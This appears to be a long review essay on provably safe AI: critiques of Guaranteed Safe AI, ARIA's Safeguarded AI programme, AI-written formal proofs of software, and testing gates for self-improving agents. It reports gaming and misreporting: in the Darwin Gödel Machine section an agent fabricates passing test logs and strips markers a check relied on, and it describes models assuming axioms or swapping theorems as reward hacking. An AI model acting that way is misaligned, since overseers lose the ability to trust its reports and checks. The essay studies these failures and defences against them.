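Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and called separate critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive.

Dickson objected mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that certain bugs could not make the program fail, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%. Dickson also pointed to self-driving cars. Companies have strong reasons to want a proof that their cars will not crash, but none has one.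 At best, he expected guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

Ammann answered that a model does not have to be exact. It can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and a proof based on that limit is valid as long as the limit holds. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, and bound propagation works on the same principle. Ammann's example of a useful simplification was a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers could not model exactly how the soft rubber of the bat meets the ball, so they used a simulation with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledged that this simplification has no proved limit on its error, so the example does not show that approximate models can support a guarantee.

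Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers have rules for building them, millions of people rely on those bridges, and an AI could prove that a new design follows the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. A critic replied that design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that present rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and called for stronger ones, which leaves open how anyone would find rules without such gaps.

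People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. This can work for pedestrians, because they can only move so fast. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do the same for human psychology. Hardly any message will be provably harmless if the model allows a reader to react to it in almost any way, and someone has to justify any tighter limits on those reactions.

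### Missing data about the state of the world

Even a perfect model needs initial conditions, and Dickson argued that nobody can measure them in enough detail. Researchers at Google took years to map about one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson complained that the 2024 proposal mentions initial conditions only in a footnote.

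Ammann replied that complete data are necessary only for exact predictions. To prove that a quantity stays below a limit, it can be enough to know the range in which it starts. Ammann is right, and reachability analysis already works this way. But the computed ranges can grow too large to be useful, as they did for the docking spacecraft, and nobody has shown that useful limits for a human body can be computed from incomplete data.

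### DNA, neural networks and tools

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million programmers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objected that requiring a synthesis machine to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans amounted to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

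Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant what Hatfield-Dodds attacked. In his version, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse everything else. That is feasible, and stricter than a list of forbidden sequences, though it would also stop researchers from ordering anything new without approval. It is a better proposal than the one published in 2023, when he and Tegmark wrote that design software would refuse designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", which is much closer to what Hatfield-Dodds attacked.

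Hatfield-Dodds also thought that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. Omohundro largely agreed about transformers and said this was why the proposals put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI may run any computation, but its solution takes effect only if the gatekeeper accepts the accompanying proof.

Hatfield-Dodds argued that this only moved the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He preferred that people study the threats directly. Ammann answered that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Both are right, but making the assumptions explicit does not show that they are true.

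Some people hope to replace general AI agents with verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that ordinary software could compete with machine learning at the tasks where learning works best. He also thought the distinction between tools and agents was unstable, since a user can ask a tool which action would be best, carry it out automatically and repeat this in a loop. Omohundro responded that people can solve their problems with an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. That would stop such a loop where a gatekeeper controls the equipment, but it does not help with problems that nobody can state formally.

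### Disputes about time and about the word "guarantee"

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but not to help model the world in time. Experts had spent decades on physics and biology without coming close to the models required, and he doubted that adding many more workers of human ability would change this soon. If the plan has to wait for superintelligence, it will come too late to prevent the danger. Ammann thought it reasonable to expect AI tools to extend formal modelling to much more complex systems soon. They disagreed about timing, and so far AI has improved far more visibly at proof than at producing the kind of models Dickson had in mind.

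Part of the disagreement is only about the meaning of "guarantee." Dickson took the proposals to promise a failure rate of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro invited that reading by describing guarantees that no intelligence can overcome. But Dalrymple and colleagues also count a sound limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and even an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computation. Calling such an estimate a guarantee stretches the word too far because, as Ammann admits, at any given moment it may not account for the one case that matters.

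Hatfield-Dodds argued that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no reason to plan to monitor the world for surprises. But the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor like Fulton and Platzer's checks whether the condition still holds. His stronger objection was that advocates point to simple, closed systems to show that their plan is feasible, and to general AI to show that it is necessary.

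A working demonstration could settle whether anyone can build models of people and living bodies that are both sound and precise enough to be useful, but there had been none by late 2026.

### ARIA's programme and its change of plan

The best-funded attempt to provide a demonstration was British. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, put £59 million into a programme led by David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a workflow in which AI helps experts to write a world model and a specification, and people review every change. AI then trains a controller that is easy to verify and searches for a proof that it is safe. A verified proof checker decides whether anyone may use it. Each of the programme's three parts was meant to answer a common doubt:

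- Scaffolding, meaning languages and software for models and proofs, would answer the doubt that anyone can specify safety in the real world.
- Machine learning would answer the doubt that a provably safe controller could compete with an ordinary one.
- Applications, such as balancing a power grid, would answer the doubt that anyone would use the result.

Dalrymple gave an example of a specification, which in words is:

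P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The comparison with doing nothing means the AI is not to blame for accidents it merely fails to prevent. The formula also treats one injured person and a million alike, because its only test is whether anyone is injured. A society that cared about the difference would have to add limits.

The larger aim was political. Countries and companies might find it in their interest to wait if scientists agreed that provable safeguards could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

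In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine learning phase while it was choosing a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought most of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon appear anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have selected any team.

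He later became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. The programme's second plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million once set aside for fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and a lower chance of timely international agreement on the gatekeeper workflow. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, which was meant to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that developers had meanwhile made risky models openly available.

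The new tools are for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. A shared database would store models, specifications and proofs, and could reject any theorem without a valid proof. Other tools would help people examine the specifications, because people still have to trust these and the assumptions behind them once machines write and check the proofs. Ammann lists as an unsolved problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use. Dickson had already pointed out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell at all.

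None of the reasons given for the change is that the critics were right about the physical world. But the programme has cancelled the work that would have most directly tested whether a provably safe controller can compete with an ordinary one, and it has moved to cybersecurity, where the critics' objections are weakest. A proof about a firewall needs models of a processor and the messages that can reach it, which engineers know how to write. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led DARPA's HACMS programme, and the new plan is close to HACMS with AI writing the proofs.

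## Proofs of software written by AI, 2021 to 2026

ARIA's new plan relies on AI to write most of the proofs, which language models have only recently become good at. In 2021, OpenAI published Codex, a language model trained to write programs, and judged each program by running it on a few test inputs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides the stricter task of verified code generation into three parts: the program, its specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification for every input.

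### How a model and a checker work together

Suppose the task is to find a number x in a list a with n entries, numbered from 0. The specification has two conditions on the result r:

1. If r ≥ 0, then r is a position in the list and a[r] = x.
2. If r < 0, then no entry in the list equals x.

A language model writes this program:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] = x then return i
    i = i + 1
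return -1
```

The verifier cannot try every possible list, so the model also has to supply a loop invariant. Its first attempt might be "no entry from position 0 up to and including position i equals x". The verifier rejects this and reports that the invariant can fail before the loop starts, because x may be at position 0. The model then tries "no entry before position i equals x", and the verifier accepts the proof. This invariant holds at the start because there are no earlier entries, and each pass through the loop preserves it. If the loop runs to the end, i has reached n, so x is not in the list and −1 is the right answer.

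Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works roughly like this, and Verus does the same for Rust programs. Both use an SMT solver to fill in the steps between the hints. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that writing the hints takes a knowledge of logic that most programmers lack. Dafny's developers built a tool in which a language model adds the hints. In the proof assistant Lean, the model writes the proof steps itself and a small kernel checks the result.

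A wrong proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. Proof-carrying code worked the same way in 1996, except that a human supplied the proof instead of a model. The argument is strongest for Lean and Rocq, whose kernels are small. Dafny users also have to trust an SMT solver, a much larger program.

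The checker cannot detect a wrong specification, because it compares the program only with the specification and has no other record of what the user wanted. If someone leaves out the second condition above, a program consisting only of `return -1` meets the specification, and the proof is valid. A precondition that no input can satisfy, such as n < 0, is worse, because then every program passes. Logicians call such a proof vacuous, and *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), on failures in verified code written by language models, takes its title from that term.

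### Benchmark scores

DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs, tests the easier half of the work. The model receives a program and its specification with the hints removed, and has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best model succeeded on 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a later re-run in which the best single model reached about 89%, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reported 92.7% for a system that repairs its own attempts using the verifier's error messages.

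Writing both the program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested models on writing both from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. One likely reason for the gap is that Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, while a Verus proof has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for its type. The models' Lean training data also contained much more mathematics than software verification.

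Scores on Lean benchmarks have since risen quickly. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that the company's system scored 100% on the Lean benchmark Verina and 94% on a set of 100 tasks from real software, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 65%. These benchmarks differ too much for their scores to form a single trend, but short, well-specified problems are clearly no longer very difficult for AI systems.

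A high score doesn't show that the code is good. Breen and colleagues also tested their system on 250 competition problems and found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things. For example, a program can be correct but too slow to use.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the same approach to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier turned explanations of small transformers into proofs, co-wrote the paper.

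The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs enormous numbers of generated inputs. Each library in it has one or more fuzz tests, small programs that pass a string of bytes to the library and watch for a crash. The team turned the expected outcome of such a test into a theorem. In words:

For every input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

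Attackers often exploit memory-safety errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Fuzzing cannot cover every input, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below the size limit. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and that the work took a few weeks.

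Taking the specifications from existing tests was sensible, because the model that wrote the proofs did not also write the specifications. But the property is modest. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The theorem also covers only the parts of a library that the test can reach.

Some of the programs crashed, and Claude had to find and patch the bugs before a proof was possible. Some of these bugs had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs for these programs cover only the patched code, so users of the old versions get no guarantee. Claude found no proof for some other tests. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those tests, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, so that others can check the work.

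Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. The human effort was small by comparison. Anthropic's post names 15 authors, and if all 15 had worked on it full time for four weeks, the total would be little more than one person-year. That estimate excludes computing costs and any time spent on earlier tools.

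### Comparison with seL4

The figures of one person-year for 123 libraries and 20 for a single kernel are not directly comparable, because the theorems are very different. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel follows its full specification, and freedom from crashes is only one consequence of that. It needed invariants spanning the whole kernel, while proofs about separate test programs need nothing similar.

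The new proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per test. That is nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof, though they prove a much weaker property. They may be longer partly because they deal with machine instructions instead of C. Length also matters less when nobody has to write or read the proof.

The new work goes further than the seL4 proof. The 123 libraries, unlike seL4, were not designed for proof. The 2009 seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, an assumption that proofs about compiled code do not need.

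### Signal's encryption

A Google DeepMind project tried to prove deeper properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Their co-authors included Pushmeet Kohli, who had worked on verifying neural networks at DeepMind in 2019.

Their system separates the specification from the proof. One AI agent drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searches for proofs on its own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The theorems concern machine code for AArch64, the processor design in most phones. They establish, among other things:

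- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again.
- **Authentication:** a message comes from the person it appears to come from.

Earlier proofs about widely used protocols had not connected guarantees like these to the unmodified code that people run. The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof and found no new vulnerabilities. The work took four weeks, according to a WIRED article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026).

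The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proof also omits group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through things like how long a calculation takes).

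| | seL4 (2009) | 123 libraries (2026) | Signal (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property | C code follows a full specification | Test programs do not crash | Messages stay secret and authentic |
| Designed for proof | Yes | No | No |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 180 million | 6.5 million |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks | Four weeks |

### What people still have to trust

The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to get right, three times the length of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The Signal figures fit this argument well.

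Axioms are another weak point. Lean and Rocq let a user assume a statement without proving it, so a model trying to finish a proof could assume the statement it was supposed to prove. It could also replace the theorem with an easier one. The company Axiom treats this as a form of reward hacking and guards against it with Lean's comparator, a tool that checks that the theorem is unchanged and that its proof uses only permitted axioms.

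A bug in the proof checker could let a false proof through. An honest person is unlikely to trigger one without noticing, but an AI that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts may find a bug that no person would have looked for. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out that Lean has several independent kernels, the programs that check proofs. If users ran them all, a false proof would have to get past every one, and few bugs are likely to be shared by all of them.

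The proofs about the 123 libraries also assume a RISC-V processor, a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a certain model of Linux. Most servers and laptops have other processors, so they run different machine code, generated by a different part of the compiler. Their owners benefit from the patches, but the proofs don't cover the code their computers run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the first steps towards similar proofs for x86 processors, which are far more common and harder to model.

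Translation tools and supporting code can fail too. The Ethereum Foundation lists both among the things that one of its Lean projects has to trust, or would have to trust if it ran the code. After AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct, a programmer used Claude to attack it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the application's own code in 105 million test runs. The two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the runtime that Lean programs depend on. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified distributed systems in 2017 were also outside what the proofs covered.

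### Checking the specification

No proof can show that a specification matches what people want, but there are ways to find mistakes in it, the most basic of which is to read it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a cryptographic protocol for which people might have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Claude made the review much easier by writing a document that placed each formal statement beside its English version, though a person still has to notice when the two differ.

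A second method is to test the specification against known bugs. When the DeepMind team applied their system to old versions of Signal with vulnerabilities its developers had long since fixed, the proofs failed where the bugs were. A vacuous specification would have accepted the faulty versions. This is strong evidence that the specification catches those bugs, but weaker evidence that it would catch kinds nobody has seen yet.

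If a proof is about a model of a program, one can also test the model against the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. Before attempting any proofs, the project ran each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026 this agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The comparison with real Python is the more convincing check, because two agents based on the same model may misunderstand a function in the same way.

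These methods take human time, even when AI writes the proofs. Category, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. AI agents were much less effective then, but with better ones, people would still have to decide that the ability to pay fees was the right thing to prove.

### Verified software underneath AI

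Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's most modest request in 2015 was for AI systems to run on verified software. This request is now closer to being met than any of their others, because AI has made proofs practical for code that was not designed to be verified.

A fully verified AI system is still some way off. Such a system runs on an operating system, device drivers and graphics processors as well as libraries, and the proofs about the 123 libraries assume that Linux behaves correctly. The 2015 document also asked for learning software that provably implements the intended algorithm. Proving that a program never crashes does not establish this, because training code with a wrong formula can run without crashing.

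Verified libraries would make it harder for attackers to break into the computers that run AI, and for an AI to escape from them. But a proof about a library is no evidence about the intentions or judgement of the AI running on it. For example, if an AI decides to send someone instructions for building a weapon, a verified messaging library will deliver them intact and keep them secret.

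## Tests in place of proofs for self-improving systems, 2023 to 2026

AI can now write proofs about ordinary software, but systems that rewrite their own code still decide which changes to keep by testing them. Most of these systems are coding agents, which consist of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Since the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023, several groups have let AI rewrite this program while the model stays the same.

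### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of an agent that rewrites itself but dropped his requirement of a proof. It argued that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. Even a change that seems obviously beneficial, such as giving a coding agent more tools, may not help, because a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The effect depends on how a large language model reacts to the tool, and nobody has axioms that describe this.

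The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and overwrite files. It keeps an archive of working agents and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
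3. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising agents attempt 200 in total.

A new agent can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that required improvement would have ended that lineage.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, another run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the changes, progress soon slowed.

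The improvements also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The language model sometimes wrote that it had run its tests and invented a log in which they all passed. The log then became part of the text the model worked from, so the model later treated the code as tested. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine again to try to stop this. Their program recorded special markers whenever an agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

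One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it still invented tool results. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code. Sakana AI, which worked on the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that a complete record of code changes made the cheating easy to catch.

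The design was partly at fault, because the check relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. With proof-carrying code, the supplier cannot alter any part of the checker.

Later systems mostly changed how the search works. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) chooses parents by the scores of their descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools as it works, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tested the Huxley rule on tasks not used to choose the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rule raised the Polyglot score from 57.4% to 64.0%, a smaller gain from a much higher starting score.

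An agent that writes proofs may still have no proof that changes to its own code are improvements. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their methods for proving theorems. A protected copy of Lean checked each proof, but benchmark scores were the only basis for accepting changes to the agents' code. Over 15 generations, the share of separate test problems solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. However, one high-scoring agent from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%, fewer than the original agent.

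### A program that is good only if rejected

A better automatic test cannot fully solve this problem. Moser and colleagues proved in October 2026 that no test that always reaches a decision can judge every change correctly. They call such a test a gate. It compares an old program with a new one, and is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

For the proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. Now consider this program q:

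```
if gate(p, q) accepts:
    output 0
else:
    output 1
```

If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. The program q has to refer to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem shows how to write such a program.

Rice's theorem (1953) already implies much of this. It shows that, for any property of what programs compute, no program can decide which programs have it, unless all of them do or none do. Moser and colleagues accept that their result about gates is close to a restatement of the theorem. But their proof constructs a program on which the gate fails, and this program resembles an agent that has learned to predict its evaluator.

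The result also extends to an easier task, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. It holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list, because the list can include a program that runs the gate and performs badly if chosen and well if not. Adding randomness does not help, because a deterministic program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more likely answer. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

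It also does not rule out a sound gate that rejects some good changes, such as one that requires a proof, as proof-carrying code does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must reject infinitely many real improvements. This matters less in practice because a real agent proposes only finitely many changes.

### What a time limit fixes

The problem disappears if the score counts only answers that arrive within a fixed number of steps, and the gate checks a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal and compare the scores. Running the gate takes longer than the time limit, so a program such as q that runs the gate inside itself cannot answer in time and scores 0.

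This makes the gate sound and complete for the measured score, which may differ from the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises the measured score each time while the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
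| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one answer and ruins another. The gate accepts all three updates, although none of the programs is trying to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The example assumes that a late answer is as good as a quick one, but the same problem can arise whenever a score leaves out something that matters.

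A few tests can settle infinitely many cases if the designers know enough about the program. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and must decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the sum is odd. The answers for 1, 3 and 5 determine the rule for every number, but the answers for 3, 5 and 6 do not, because the answer for 6 always follows from the other two. Lu also proves that no general method can take an arbitrary program and work out which questions would be enough. Without enough knowledge of the program, tests on a sample can give only a probability.

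### An error budget for many changes

Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time. An agent that proposes 100 useless changes then has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the errors are independent. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, avoid this by dividing one error budget among all the attempts. With a total budget δ, attempt k may wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most:

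αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

For δ = 0.05, the allowed error probability is 0.025 on the first attempt, about 0.0083 on the second and about 0.0042 on the third. After k attempts these add up to 0.05 × k/(k + 1), which is always below 0.05. The chance that the agent ever accepts a change that is not an improvement therefore stays below 5%, however many changes it proposes.

Later attempts need more evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. With one of the tests Wu and colleagues describe, about 236,000 examples are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a real gain of one percentage point on the first attempt. On the billionth attempt, about 1.34 million are enough. MIRI's researchers had argued that an agent making a billion changes would need formal proof to be reliable enough. This calculation seems to offer an alternative, but it covers only the average score on a fixed source of examples, not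 rare disasters or corrupted goals. It also assumes that the sampling and the evaluation software are faultless, and nobody can be sure of that to one part in a billion billion.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier. The first proposed change corrected 3,941 of the old version's errors in 25,000 random draws and introduced 954 new ones, so the program accepted it. The second corrected 401 and introduced 405, so the program rejected it. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would have led to the same decisions.

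In one of their simulations, an eight-example check let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The error budget let through no such changes in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed almost nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test at each attempt did as well with fewer evaluations. In four other simulations, the error budget reduced false acceptances but also blocked useful changes, and the agents ended with lower scores than under the ordinary test.

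### A cap on flexibility

Another danger is that an agent becomes so flexible that it can fit any data, including noise. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by the largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every possible way. For example, a classifier that uses the sign of a polynomial of degree d can do this for d + 1 points on a line. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, that number may grow without limit.

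They prove that a PAC guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if this number stays bounded for the combined set of all functions the agent could ever reach. Their rule accepts a change only if the error on separate test data falls by a set margin and the new functions belong to a family of limited flexibility that the designers chose in advance. If every accepted change must reduce the true error by at least one percentage point, an agent that starts with a 30% error rate can make at most 30 changes.

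Like the PAC bound for a million-parameter network, this theorem has to hold for even the worst possible source of data, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses its guarantee but may still learn well. The agent must also be unable to weaken the rule. The three researchers admit that letting it edit its own gatekeeper leads to a regress. Wu and colleagues likewise don't let the agent change the evaluator or the error budget.

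### AI development in 2026

AI helps the leading laboratories build new models and the programs around them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system could yet design and build its own successor alone. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate, published with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September, relies on ratings by the company's own models.

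Claude's research judgment has also improved. In an internal experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

How much this speeds up progress is harder to measure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had earlier estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that making researchers' work about five times as fast would be enough.

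METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, which mainly helped researchers rather than working alone.

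Laboratories use evaluations, such as benchmark scores, tests for dangerous behaviour and risk reports, to decide whether to use and release new models. None has a proof that a new frontier model is better or safer than the one that helped build it. The theorem about automatic gates does not strictly apply, because people still take part in these decisions, but it would apply to a laboratory that left the decisions entirely to AI.

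Outsiders also cannot check an evaluation the way they could check a proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have.
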